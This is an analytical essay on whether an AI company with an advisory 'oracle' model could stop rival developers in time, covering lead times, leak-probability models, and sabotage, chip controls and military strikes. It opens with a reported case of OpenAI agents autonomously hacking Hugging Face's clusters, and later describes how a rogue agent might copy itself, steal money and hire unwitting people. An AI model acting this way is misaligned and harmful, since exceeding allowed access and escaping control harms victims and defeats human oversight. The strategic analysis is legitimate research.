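According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's models began the attack on 9 July and ended it on 13 July, after about 17,600 actions. Most of them failed, but the agents were making two or three attempts a minute and could quickly replace a route that did not work. They gained administrator access to several of Hugging Face's computer clusters in under 13 hours. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, gives the dates on which OpenAI worked out what had happened:

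- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed an attack by autonomous AI agents. OpenAI got in touch to ask whether the attack had affected it.
- **19 July:** OpenAI identified an attack on its own copy of Artifactory, a program for storing and distributing software, and began to revoke the credentials involved.
- **20 July:** OpenAI asked Hugging Face for help in revoking some stolen credentials. Hugging Face had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.

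OpenAI made the connection 11 days after the attack began and a week after it ended. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing The Wall Street Journal, gives about ten days from the intrusion on 11 July to OpenAI's confirmation. Hugging Face was quicker and, with help from a Chinese open-weight model, ended the attack two days after detecting it.

The technical report that OpenAI later published describes earlier signs. Agents used Artifactory in unexpected ways to communicate with one another in May, and compromised it in early July, which caused an outage. The first of these events came at least seven weeks before 19 July. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's 37-page report came out on 26 August, along with a 91-page analysis by the research firms METR and Redwood Research. The outside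 analysis covered only 7 to 13 July, so a public account of one week of activity took more than six weeks.

Stopping a rival would be harder in several ways. OpenAI had its own logs and could question its own engineers, while the company would have to infer from outside what a rival was doing. OpenAI also needed nobody's permission to revoke its credentials, and Hugging Face was defending its own computers. But OpenAI was not expecting its agents to attack anyone, whereas the company would be watching its rivals closely, with an oracle to help interpret the evidence, so it might reasonably hope to take less than 11 days.

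An 11-day delay would use up about 9% of a four-month lead, which the company could probably tolerate, but 22% of a seven-week lead. If the company missed the early signs for as long as OpenAI did, a seven-week lead would be over before anyone had asked the oracle a question. An oracle that only answers questions does not fix this problem with attention, because somebody has to think of asking whether anything is wrong. The staff could ask it every morning, if they also gave it the latest logs.

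### Would a hostile agent have to wait too?

The time condition assumes that the company is too late once a rival finishes a dangerous agent. This may be too strict, because the agent would also need time to do damage. The engineer thought that a rogue AI would face the same delays as a company attempting a pivotal act, since "the same bootstrapping must occur first". No factory works entirely without people, who bring in materials, adjust the machines for new products and assemble the parts. To act without human help, an AI would first have to get people to build it a new kind of factory.

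If H is the time the agent needs between its release and some irreversible harm, the condition becomes

t<sub>ask</sub> + t<sub>check</sub> + t<sub>decide</sub> + t<sub>build</sub> + t<sub>act</sub> < L + H

Suppose the company's plan takes five months, three of which it spends waiting for parts. With a four-month lead, it finishes a month after the rival's agent appears. If the agent also has to wait three months for parts before it can do irreversible harm, the company finishes with two months to spare. But if the agent can do that harm within a week using only software, the company finishes more than three weeks too late.

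A hostile agent would probably face fewer delays than the company. It does not need a board's approval or a merger licence, and it can run many copies of itself. The agents in the Hugging Face attack took hours to gain control of someone else's computers. They did not cause a catastrophe, but a more capable agent could use a similar head start to copy itself to many places, steal money and hire people who do not know whom they are working for. It might then need months to build anything new, but the company could no longer stop it by shutting down one laboratory.

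Just as the company can ask for a plan that needs no new hardware, an agent can look for a way to do harm with existing machines, laboratories and weapons. The engineer's argument is persuasive about an AI that wants to replace human industry and run the world without people. It is less reassuring if the AI only needs to do enough damage to stop people from interfering, or is willing to keep working for its owners while they build its factories.

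H could still be long enough to matter, particularly if the agent needs physical resources that people would notice it collecting. But a company that relies on H must expect to face a working agent, which the rival may be using to defend itself. Plans that would have worked against the rival's staff in the third month may fail in the fifth. The company could ask its oracle to estimate H for each rival's agent and to write a separate plan in case the lead runs out. Some parts of that plan, such as fixing security flaws in widely used software and agreeing with data centres on how to disconnect a runaway system, would be worth starting on the first day.

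## Whether preparations could stay secret

The company can fix security flaws in public, but a plan to shut down its rivals will work only if they don't learn of it too soon. A rival that knows it is a target can move its hardware to places the company doesn't know about, skip safety tests to finish sooner, or attack first. The company's own government could also seize the oracle. The engineer who emphasised manufacturing delays expected the nearest state to do this as soon as it learned that a company had AGI.

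The earlier a leak comes, the more it helps a rival. If a rival needs six weeks to move its chips, it could save all of them after a leak in the second month, but it will save few if the leak comes one week before the company acts. The company would therefore have to keep its secret for about the first 11 weeks of its 17-week lead.

A coalition that works openly has much less to keep secret. If several governments agree to inspect data centres and punish violations, they want every developer to know, because a penalty deters only people who have heard of it. They would still keep the dates of surprise inspections secret, but a leak would spoil one inspection and leave the agreement in place. However, a developer outside the coalition could use the months of public negotiation to hide chips.

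### How many people can know

The physicist David Robert Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, built a simple model of leaks to show that a faked Moon landing or a suppressed cancer cure would soon have come out. If N people know a secret and each has a probability p of exposing it in a year, by accident or on purpose, the chance of exposure within t years is

L = 1 − exp(−t × (1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>))

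If each of N people independently has a chance p of leaking the secret in a year, the chance that all of them keep it is (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>, and the chance that at least one leaks it is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>. Grimes uses the second number as the expected number of leaks per year and assumes that a single leak ends the secret.

He estimated p from three secrets that insiders exposed. At most 30,000 people knew about PRISM, the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance programme, which came out after about six years. In the Tuskegee study, US health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis. Grimes counts 6,700 people and 25 years. The third case is misconduct in the FBI's forensic laboratory, with 500 people and six years. If each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, p is at least 4.09 in a million for PRISM, 4.20 in a million for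 Tuskegee and 245 in a million for the FBI. The lowest and highest of these rates give the following chances of exposure within one year:

| People who know | At 4.09 in a million | At 245 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.04% | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 19.5% |
| 100,000 | 28.5% | 63.2% |

At the higher rate, 1,000 people would have a 7% chance of exposing the plan during a four-month lead. On these figures, the company could tell several hundred people and probably still surprise its rivals.

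The 63.2% in the table is much too low. At the higher rate, 100,000 people should produce about 24 leaks a year, but the formula caps the expected number at one, so even a million people would have the same 63.2% chance of a leak. Grimes measured time in weeks in a later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021). Converting the higher rate in the same way raises the chance for 100,000 people to almost 100% and changes the figures for the smaller groups little.

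The original formula was also wrong for groups that change in size, because it multiplied the latest leak rate by the whole time elapsed. The calculated chance that a secret had come out could therefore fall as the people who knew it died. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) adds up the risk over time instead, which doesn't change the results for groups of constant size. The correction matters to the company because its group would grow. Suppose 100 people plan for six months and 1,000 people then carry out the plan for another six. At the higher rate, the corrected formula gives an 11% chance of exposure, compared with almost 20% under the original.

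### What the leak rates miss

The two rates differ by a factor of 60, and the right one for the company could be outside that range. The philosopher Kurtis Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that Grimes could use only secrets that came out. Including secrets that are still hidden would lower the rate, but nobody can count them. Grimes also counted an agency's whole staff as if everyone had known the secret. If only 300 of the 30,000 people at the National Security Agency knew about PRISM, its leak rate would be about 100 times higher. Grimes chose large numbers to be generous to the conspirators, so his rates are too low for these three cases but may still be too high for secrets in general.

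Hagen also doubts that one leak is enough. In 2006 Mark Klein, a technician at the phone company AT&T, alleged that his employer was giving the agency access to vast amounts of data. Two agency employees raised similar alarms, but not much happened until Edward Snowden produced documents in 2013. This is reassuring if the company is worried about press coverage, but a rival developer does not need proof that would convince the public. It could move its chips because of a rumour, or send its own hackers to check whether it was true.

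A fixed rate per person also ignores what people could gain by talking. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* discusses the philosopher Charles Pigden's idea that a conspiracy is "defectible" if its members would lose little and gain a lot by leaving it. The engineer expected competitors to try to hire away the company's staff for perhaps $2 million a year. An employee who thought the plan might start a war would have a reason to talk even without the money.

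Grimes deliberately left out discovery by outsiders, which is the biggest omission for this purpose. Suppose a hostile intelligence service would find out about a plan like this once every two years on average, which adds 0.5 to the expected number of exposures per year. For 100 people over four months, at Grimes's higher rate, the chance of exposure would then rise from 0.8% to 16%. Halving the group to 50 would reduce that chance by only about 0.3 percentage points. If a capable service is looking, the company gains more from protecting its computers than from telling fewer people.

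### What the Manhattan Project kept secret

The Manhattan Project is the usual example of a huge project that was kept secret. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, found that it had 125,310 employees at its peak and had employed about half a million people by August 1945. Turnover among builders was high, with about 20% of the construction workers at Hanford leaving in an average month, so the project soon had many former employees who might talk.

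Most Americans learned of the Manhattan Project on 6 August 1945, when President Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, they were astounded that an operation comparable in size to the car industry had been kept secret. Officials had divided up the information so that few workers knew what they were making. In a June 1943 directive quoted by the Atomic Heritage Foundation, the Office of Censorship had also asked editors not to mention atomic energy.

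Information about the Manhattan Project leaked even within the United States. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014), drawing on the project's declassified history, reports that counterintelligence agents handled more than 1,500 cases of leaked information. Most were careless talk. In 1943 several clergymen in the South preached about the energy in uranium-235, and investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college. In March 1944 a Cleveland newspaper printed a story about a "Forbidden City" in New Mexico, which its reporter had pieced together from rumours in Santa Fe. History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project* cites Wellerstein's account that work on an atomic weapon was something of an "open secret" in Washington. These cases support Hagen, since many facts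 got out but the public did not put them together.

Soviet intelligence learned in September 1941 that Britain and the United States were discussing a bomb, almost a year before the US Army set up the Manhattan Project, according to OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, a history from the US Department of Energy. Few aspects of the work stayed hidden from it for long, while Germany and Japan heard only rumours. The department thinks ideology was the main reason for the difference, because most of the people who helped the Soviet Union volunteered out of conviction. Three of them worked at the Los Alamos laboratory at the same time without knowing about one another. *Betrayal, treason, lies, and spies* (Gibson, 2025) recounts how declassified documents revealed a fourth spy there only in 2019.

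Los Alamos had at most about 2,000 staff. Four spies among that many people over roughly two years is one per 1,000 people per year, about four times Grimes's highest rate. The comparison is crude and counts only identified spies, but it suggests that a determined intelligence service can learn a secret much sooner than the public does.

Spying probably brought the first Soviet bomb forward by 12 to 18 months. If spying on the company's research saved a rival AI developer even a third of that time, the company's four-month lead would be gone. The United States still built its bomb first because the Soviet Union could copy the work but couldn't stop it. The company's rivals, however, might be able to stop the plan, or at least evade it. But the company has to keep its secret for only a few months, while the Manhattan Project lasted 35 months.

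### Security at AI companies

The company would have to keep its secret in an industry with poor defences against espionage. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, told Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours in September 2025 that he thought it quite plausible that China would steal a leading American model. Security staff at the companies had told him that they were probably "penetrated" already, and that the Chinese government could take whatever it really wanted. They saw their job as making theft difficult and annoying. This account is second-hand, and the staff were describing a working assumption that may be more pessimistic than the facts, though they have little reason to exaggerate how badly they are doing.

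Rodriguez notes that the security measures most likely to work would slow the companies down in the race. If separate networks, searches and background checks slowed all the leading company's work by 15%, they would use up about two and a half weeks of its lead.

The company's own employees may be a greater risk than foreign spies. Some signed the July open letter on pacing AI research, and people who publicly ask for international coordination may well object to a private plan to disable other laboratories. Signing is only weak evidence that they would leak, since the letter revealed no secrets. But they also have friends and former colleagues at those laboratories, so their position is closer to that of the scientists who sympathised with the Soviet Union than to that of a German agent trying to get in from outside.

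Even if the company kept its preparations completely secret, the secret would probably not last long after it acted. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on its systems three days after it ended. A company that hacked three rivals could expect at least one of them to disclose the attack as quickly, so it would have to finish its plan by then or be able to continue in public.

### What an oracle changes

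An oracle could replace many of the planners, who usually know the most about a plan. If a few directors could question the oracle, the company might not need a strategy department, chip experts or economists. People would still have to build the equipment, carry out the operation and sign the orders. At its peak, the Manhattan Project had more than 60 employees for every one at Los Alamos, so an oracle that did all the laboratory's physics would have reduced the project's workforce only slightly.

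An oracle might replace some of the people who could leak a project's secrets, but not all of them. Of the four known spies at Los Alamos, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall were physicists, whom an oracle might have made unnecessary. David Greenglass was a machinist and Oscar Seborer an Army technician, and the project would have needed people like them anyway.

The oracle might also keep the builders from learning what they were building. Kokotajlo imagines a superintelligent AI that watches unskilled workers through their phones and tells them where each part goes. Workers directed this way could assemble a machine without seeing its full design. But it would be harder to keep the project secret from banks and customs offices, because they will ask what a purchase is for. The company would have to tell them the truth or give a false answer that an investigator could check.

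Using the oracle also creates a new risk, because its records of questions and answers would contain the entire plan. A hacker who copied them would learn everything the company had divided among its staff. The company would also have to restrict who could use the oracle, because an honest one might well give a good answer to an employee who asked what the directors were probably preparing.

A rival with a similar oracle might detect preparations without a spy. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that British and American scientists had suddenly published much less about nuclear fission, and he wrote to warn Stalin. An AI company would leave similar clues if it stopped publishing, hired specialists in industrial control systems and bought unusual components. Suppose a rival starts with a 5% suspicion that the company is planning an attack. It then sees three independent signs,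 each five times as likely if the company is planning an attack as if it isn't. The odds rise from 1:19 to 125:19, which is a probability of about 87%.

The rival could also ask its own oracle to list the best ways for the company to attack the rival. If the two oracles are about equally capable and know similar facts, the list will probably include the company's plan. The company could choose at random among its 20 best plans, so that the rival had to prepare for all of them, but the chosen plan would usually not be its best. A rival a few months behind might have a weaker oracle and would know less about the company's resources. Even so, recognising preparations for an attack may be easier than inventing the attack.

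An innocent developer might stop publishing only to protect its profits, and its rivals' oracles would honestly report that an attack had become more likely. Critch's concern that plans to stop rivals create hostility would then apply even to companies with no such plan.

### Secrecy against legitimacy

People cannot object to the plan if the company keeps it secret from them. The Manhattan Project had the same problem. The Federation of American Scientists lists hidden budgets and minimal notice to Congress among the practices that the project pioneered or refined. Most members of Congress therefore had little chance to question a project that cost about $2 billion. But an elected president had approved it during a declared war, and according to its official history, people kept the secret largely out of patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers. A company that planned to break into data centres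 in peacetime would lack that authority and probably wouldn't inspire the same loyalty.

By Grimes's figures, the company could consult some critics with little added risk of exposure. Adding 30 outside reviewers to a group of 100 raises the one-year chance of exposure from 2.4% to only 3.1%, even at the higher rate. But reviewers who strongly oppose the plan have a good reason to reveal it. If five of the 30 think it is a crime, and each has a 10% chance of telling someone, there is a 41% chance that at least one will. The company would be tempted to pick reviewers who already agreed with it, and their approval would be weak evidence in the plan's favor. It could not consult the rivals' employees or governments, although they have the most to lose.

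Kokotajlo thinks it would be unacceptable for the public to learn six months late that a company had fully automated AI research. The company's plan has to fit into four months, so with that delay the public would hear of the plan only after it was over.

Emergency powers agreed in advance would save time, and they could also reduce this conflict if a legislature debated them in public. Anyone could read the law, but a few officials could keep the target and the date secret, much as a judge can approve a search without warning the suspect. This would suit a coalition of states better than a company. A company could ask its government for such a law, but its rivals would then learn roughly what it had in mind.

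## Whether available force would stop rivals or only delay them

A company that kept its plan secret until the last day would still need some way to make its rivals stop. From weakest to strongest, the main options are legal orders at home, controls on chip exports, sabotage and military strikes. The company can lawfully use almost none of these. Governments can use them all, though few could sabotage or bomb a serious AI developer in another country.

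### Who can use which means

A company can sue a competitor only over a legal wrong, so no court would close a rival's laboratory based only on the oracle's assessment that it was dangerous. Even a suit over a legal wrong may not stop the rival's work. In 2017 Waymo, the self-driving car company that grew out of Google, sued Uber, claiming that a former employee had taken its trade secrets to Uber. A judge barred the employee from working on one key component, and the companies settled after about a year. Uber kept developing self-driving cars throughout.

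A government can do much more to developers in its own country. A legislature can ban certain kinds of training, and the police can switch off the machines of a firm that ignores the ban. Such a ban would be a stronger version of the EU's enforcement powers over general-purpose models. A US ban would work only in data centres the government knew about, and it would affect the rival abroad only through what that rival got from the United States.

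Export controls can limit that rival's supply of the most advanced chips because only a few firms make them and the machines that produce them. The US government also restricts sales by foreign firms whose products depend on American technology. The company can lobby for such controls but cannot impose them.

A private company commits a crime if it breaks into a competitor's computers, even if it hopes to prevent a disaster. An intelligence service can do it on its government's orders, although the target country may treat it as an act of war. Only states have missiles. Company directors who ordered either kind of attack could expect their own government to arrest them, and their staff would have good reason to refuse.

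If the company stays within the law, it will mostly be advising a government. It can pass the oracle's answers to officials who have the powers it lacks, but those officials may want something different, such as the oracle itself.

### Chip controls on China

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. Nvidia, the leading chip designer, produced slower versions that stayed within the limits. A year later the government restricted those too, but Chinese firms had already bought many of them. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on about 2,000 of these slower chips.

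The US has since both tightened and loosened its restrictions. In April 2025 the government began requiring a licence for the H20, another chip that Nvidia had designed for China, but agreed that summer to allow sales again. In December Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the revenue, and in January 2026 officials began considering applications case by case. Amodei was still calling for restrictions on China's access to advanced chips in September 2026, so he presumably thought the existing ones were too weak.

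Nobody knows how much smaller China's seven-month gap would have been without the controls, but Chinese developers haven't stopped. The controls have also given China a strong reason to build its own chip industry, which would make future controls less effective.

A new ban on chip exports would be particularly weak over four months, because a rival would keep the chips it has already installed. If the nearest rival has enough chips to finish its agent, the ban may not delay it at all. The ban would matter more if the rival needed ten times as many chips for its next system. A government that wants to use export controls therefore has to start years before the company asks its oracle for a plan.

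### What Stuxnet did to Iran's centrifuges

Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged uranium-enriching centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant in about 2009 and 2010. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) estimates that the worm affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Iran had about 9,000 at Natanz, so it lost roughly 1,000. Inspectors watched Iran remove and replace the damaged machines over about six months.

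Destroying 11% of a rival's AI chips might delay it only briefly. A rival that needs four months with all its chips would need about 4.5 months (4 / 0.89) with the remaining 89%, so the attack would gain the company about two weeks. To delay the same rival by a year, the attackers would have to destroy 75% of its chips and prevent it from replacing them.

An AI developer may also be harder to damage in this way than a uranium plant. The engineer who emphasised manufacturing delays pointed out that Stuxnet had one well-understood target, while an attack on every AI project would have to work against many kinds of hardware and software. Developers also keep offline backups and spare machines. MIRI adds that developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can return to the last good version if something goes wrong. If they notice sabotage after three weeks, they lose about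 three weeks of work.

Doubt about whether a model has been sabotaged could delay a developer for longer than damage does. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) suggests that an attacker might tamper with a model during training, or merely claim to have done so, and notes that the model's owner might then be afraid to use it for military purposes. A reckless rival would probably take the risk, though, and the company worries most about reckless rivals.

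### Two bombing campaigns

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that before the attack Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to build a bomb, without a firm decision or much organisation. The reactor was poorly suited to producing plutonium for weapons. After the attack Saddam Hussein started a covert weapons programme that had far more money and staff and concentrated on enriching uranium instead.

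The strike removed one possible source of plutonium, and Iraq still had no bomb ten years later, when the Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended its programme. The strike's defenders can fairly say that it gained time. But if Braut-Hegghammer is right, it delayed a project that had no clear direction and caused a more serious one. An attack on an AI laboratory could do the same if it persuaded a hesitant government to fund a secret project.

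Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Trump said the attack had "obliterated" the key enrichment sites, but in a leaked early assessment the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that it had delayed the programme by only a few months. The Pentagon later estimated one to two years. Hindustan Times' *Iran nuclear program* reports that the International Institute for Strategic Studies concluded in July that the strikes had "significantly disrupted" the programme without destroying key facilities.

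The estimates differ partly because a country can lose most of its factories and still have what it needs for a bomb. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing the damage to the nuclear programme* finds that the strikes destroyed Iran's only plant for converting uranium into gas and probably many of its roughly 18,000 operating centrifuges. But another nearly 4,000 centrifuges were idle at the time and may still be usable. Iran also had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for nine or ten bombs if enriched further. Much of it is probably buried under the ruins at Isfahan, where US intelligence agencies are confident they would notice an attempt to dig it out.

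The United States began a new war against Iran in late February 2026. Five months later, Iran might still have had enough uranium for up to ten bombs, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026). Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the UN Security Council that his agency had found no repairs at the damaged facilities since June 2025. NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites* reports that he also could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material, because inspectors had no access to most of the sites.

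Other evidence points to some rebuilding. CNN found repair work in satellite images of Parchin and Pickaxe Mountain but none at Isfahan, Fordow or Natanz, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran attempting to restore nuclear sites damaged in war*. Hindustan Times cites an Israeli research centre that said Iran was working on deep underground sites near Natanz and moving sensitive equipment to better-protected places. Iranian hardliners were also calling more openly for a bomb. The strikes have probably delayed Iran considerably, but they may also have made it more determined and harder to attack, as Braut-Hegghammer found in Iraq.

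A trained AI model resembles the enriched uranium more than the centrifuges. It is the most valuable product of the effort and small enough to hide, and a rival can copy it before an attack. However, the rival needs many chips to train the next model and to run many copies of the current one. Iran can make its own centrifuges, but few countries can make advanced AI chips, so an attack on a rival's hardware might delay it for longer than the comparison with Iran suggests.

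### How often force would have to work

The company needs to stop every dangerous rival. Suppose it has six, and some action stops each of them with a probability of 0.9. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of stopping all six is

0.9<sup>6</sup> ≈ 0.53

If the action had a 90% chance of stopping each of six rivals, at least one would continue almost half the time. A 90% chance of stopping all six would require a 98.3% chance against each. With the three rivals in the original example, a 90% chance against each gives about a 73% chance of stopping all three.

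The outcomes may not be independent. If all six rivals depend on the same supplier, closing it might stop either all of them or none, in which case the chance of stopping all six would be 0.9. If at most one rival could escape, the chance would be 0.4. A government should therefore look for one action that affects every rival, though if it failed, all six would keep working. These figures don't account for any rival that nobody has noticed.

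"Stopping" a rival also usually means stopping it for a while. If an action delays a rival by d months and the next one takes r months to prepare, the government can keep the rival from making progress only while

r ≤ d

Suppose each action delays the nearest rival by six months but takes nine months to prepare. The rival then works for three months out of every nine. If it needed four more months of work to finish its agent when the first action took place, it would finish 16 months after that action. Two actions would have delayed the rival by a year, which is valuable, but would not have stopped it.

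The delays are also likely to shrink as the rival learns to protect itself. Suppose the first action delays the rival by 12 months, each later delay is 20% shorter than the one before, and each action takes six months to prepare. The first five delays are 12, 9.6, 7.7, 6.1 and 4.9 months. The fifth is shorter than the time needed to prepare the next action, so the rival begins to make progress again after a little over 40 months. The attackers could postpone this by preparing several actions at once, if they had enough people and weapons.

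About eight months passed between the attacks on Iran in June 2025 and the new war in February 2026. Iran had time to recover in between if the Defense Intelligence Agency's early estimate was right, but not if the Pentagon's was. Governments will often face this uncertainty about the delay d, and if they overestimate it, they will prepare the next action too late.

A delay is useful only if people use it well, for example to find a way to build safe agents or to negotiate a treaty. They might instead spend the time arguing. One forum writer warned that even shutting down every competing project might gain less time than people expect, because those in charge could still face pressure to decide quickly what to build. By the strict definition, none of the actions in these examples is a pivotal act unless something else makes the rivals safe before the delays end.

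### Threatening sabotage instead

A successful threat would avoid this cycle because no attack would be needed. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to sabotage any rival that makes an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each great power would hold back from building superintelligence because it would expect the others to disable the project. They think states will make such threats anyway and should organise them in ways that are less likely to cause a war.

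Under this arrangement, a state would respond to a threatening project with covert sabotage. If that failed, it could escalate to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. These steps would give the other side several chances to back down. The main trigger would be what Hendrycks and colleagues call an "intelligence recursion", in which large numbers of AI systems develop their successors without human researchers.

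States would carry out the sabotage, so this plan does not offer a lone developer a pivotal act. The developer might even be a target. A foreign government could not easily tell an oracle from an agent, and it might fear even an oracle, because a hostile government could use the answers to design weapons. In that case, building an oracle instead of an agent would give the developer little protection from sabotage.

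The company would also have to consider how strictly to secure its computers. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) advises against hardening AI projects in ways that others could see as a drastic escalation. On this view, strict security would help the company keep its plans secret, but it might also convince a rival state that the company was preparing to dominate everyone else.

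### Critics of the proposal

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary from the research organisation RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubted that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A state loses its AI programme whether it stops voluntarily or is sabotaged, so it may prefer to continue and hope that the attack fails. If sabotage has an 80% chance of success and the state would lose nothing but the programme, a state that ignores the threat still has a 20% chance of winning the race, while one that obeys has none.

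Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop such a state. The state would have to spend money protecting its project, leaving less for research. It might also avoid the riskiest methods, since those would provoke the strongest response. If it resisted every demand for talks and inspections, other states would know that they faced an aggressive rival. Hendrycks and Khoja are also mostly offering a delay, though potentially a long one, since they hope to prevent destabilising development "for some years", until states can move to a system with better verification.

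MIRI lists seven conditions for deterrence and finds serious problems with most of them. Among other things, states need a limit that rivals cannot avoid crossing, a way to see when they cross it, and a threat that outweighs what they could gain. Fully automated AI research is a poor limit because it comes late. It would also be hard to tell when a developer had crossed it, since AI systems take over research gradually. In war games that the essay's writer had seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but this only slowed the projects.

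MIRI also identifies a circular problem with inspections. A state wants to threaten sabotage so that its rival will admit inspectors, but without inspectors it may not know when to carry out the threat. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) similarly argues that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than the proposal assumes. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can work without an exact limit. The United States has never specified how bad a cyberattack on its power grid would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, yet nobody has brought the grid down. They also cite projections that a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to react, though the critics would be right if it took only a few weeks.

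Michael Mazarr, one of the RAND critics, thinks that neither the United States nor China could destroy hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he repeats the earlier warning of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja stress that the largest data centres are too big and too hot to hide easily underground, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Both sides could be partly right, since attackers might cripple the most advanced training by hitting a few sites and still leave a developer able to run the models it already has.

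In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Delaney argue that nuclear deterrence works because each side can see an attack coming, knows who launched it and can almost certainly retaliate. They say AI sabotage is less reliable because developers can rebuild data centres or move training elsewhere. Hendrycks and Khoja consider this the wrong standard because MAIM relies on disabling a project before it succeeds, as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear programme, rather than on retaliation.

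Hendrycks and Khoja made the comparison with Iran in September 2025, and later events both support and weaken their case. The new war in 2026 made American threats of preventive attack more believable. But earlier bombing had not made Iran give up its uranium or let inspectors back into most sites. The United States was also attacking a country without nuclear weapons, as Israel was in 1981. No state has bombed a nuclear-armed rival's most valuable technology programme, so nobody knows how such a rival would respond.

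Delaney later estimated the chances of MAIM slowing AI development. He assumed that the United States was leading and China was trying to stop it. He gave a 70% chance that China would expect to lose almost all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he thought there was a 60% chance that China would carry out attacks that delayed American development by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The product is

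0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

These are one analyst's judgements, and lowering each by ten percentage points would reduce the product to 0.15. Still, a one-in-four chance of a six-month slowdown matters, because the slowdown would be longer than the company's whole lead. But the company could not plan on it, and the attacks might target its own data centres.

Some critics would set the limit much earlier. MIRI suggests controlling the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres, which states can observe more easily than research progress. This would delay some benefits of AI, but it would let states act long before a rival was four months from finishing an agent. Yudkowsky made a similar proposal in *Time* in 2023, writing that countries in an agreement to halt advanced AI should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

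Mazarr would prefer that countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects and build much stronger defences against AI-enabled attacks. He argues that superintelligence will probably arrive unevenly and in many small steps, so no single moment will give one country complete dominance. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient instead of racing. If Mazarr is right about gradual progress, his approach is safer than threatening war. But it does not stop a rival from building a dangerous agent, so it depends on society surviving whatever that agent does.

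Resilience also makes sabotage less useful. Mazarr recommends dispersing, concealing and protecting AI infrastructure, which would shorten the delay from any attack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became highly resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would rest entirely on the threat of missile strikes. A state that wanted to stop a rival could then do very little short of starting a war.

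### What better advice could change

An oracle could improve targeting. Before an attack, it might point out that a rival kept a second copy of its model elsewhere, or that all six rivals relied on the same factory. If its advice raised the chance of stopping each rival from 0.9 to 0.98, the chance of stopping all six would rise from 0.53 to about 0.89. But an oracle cannot find things that left no trace in its data. Asked where Iran's uranium was in 2026, an honest oracle might only have been able to give a probability for each of several sites.

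An oracle could also improve predictions of how people will react. Israel's leaders in 1981 needed to compare the chance of an Iraqi nuclear bomb with and without an attack. Suppose an oracle had put the chance of a bomb within 15 years at 25% after an attack and 20% without one. The attack would then have made a bomb more likely even if every aircraft hit its target. In other cases, the oracle might find that a government would stop its project in return for security guarantees, making an attack unnecessary. Such forecasts would be much less certain than a list of factories, especially if a few frightened leaders had not yet decided what to do.

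Better advice could reduce the preparation time too. If a government spent three of its nine months of preparation deciding what to attack, an oracle that answered immediately would cut preparation to six months. That would just satisfy r ≤ d if delays lasted six months. The government might spend the remaining time training people, moving equipment or consulting allies, which an oracle could speed up only a little.

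An oracle cannot give the company legal authority. It can draft a legal case or collect evidence for a minister, but a judge or minister still has to sign the order. If they refuse and the company goes ahead, it commits the same crime with or without the oracle's advice. The oracle also cannot supply weapons that a country does not have. It might help design new ones, but building them would involve the manufacturing delays that already threaten the company's four-month schedule.

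The risk of escalation between nuclear powers is the hardest limit to remove, because it depends on what the other side decides. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the US government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders considering an attack on an American AI project would have to take that seriously, and American leaders would have similar worries about China. An oracle could recommend a less provocative action or warn that a leader was close to panic, but an accurate warning would not make a dangerous action safe.

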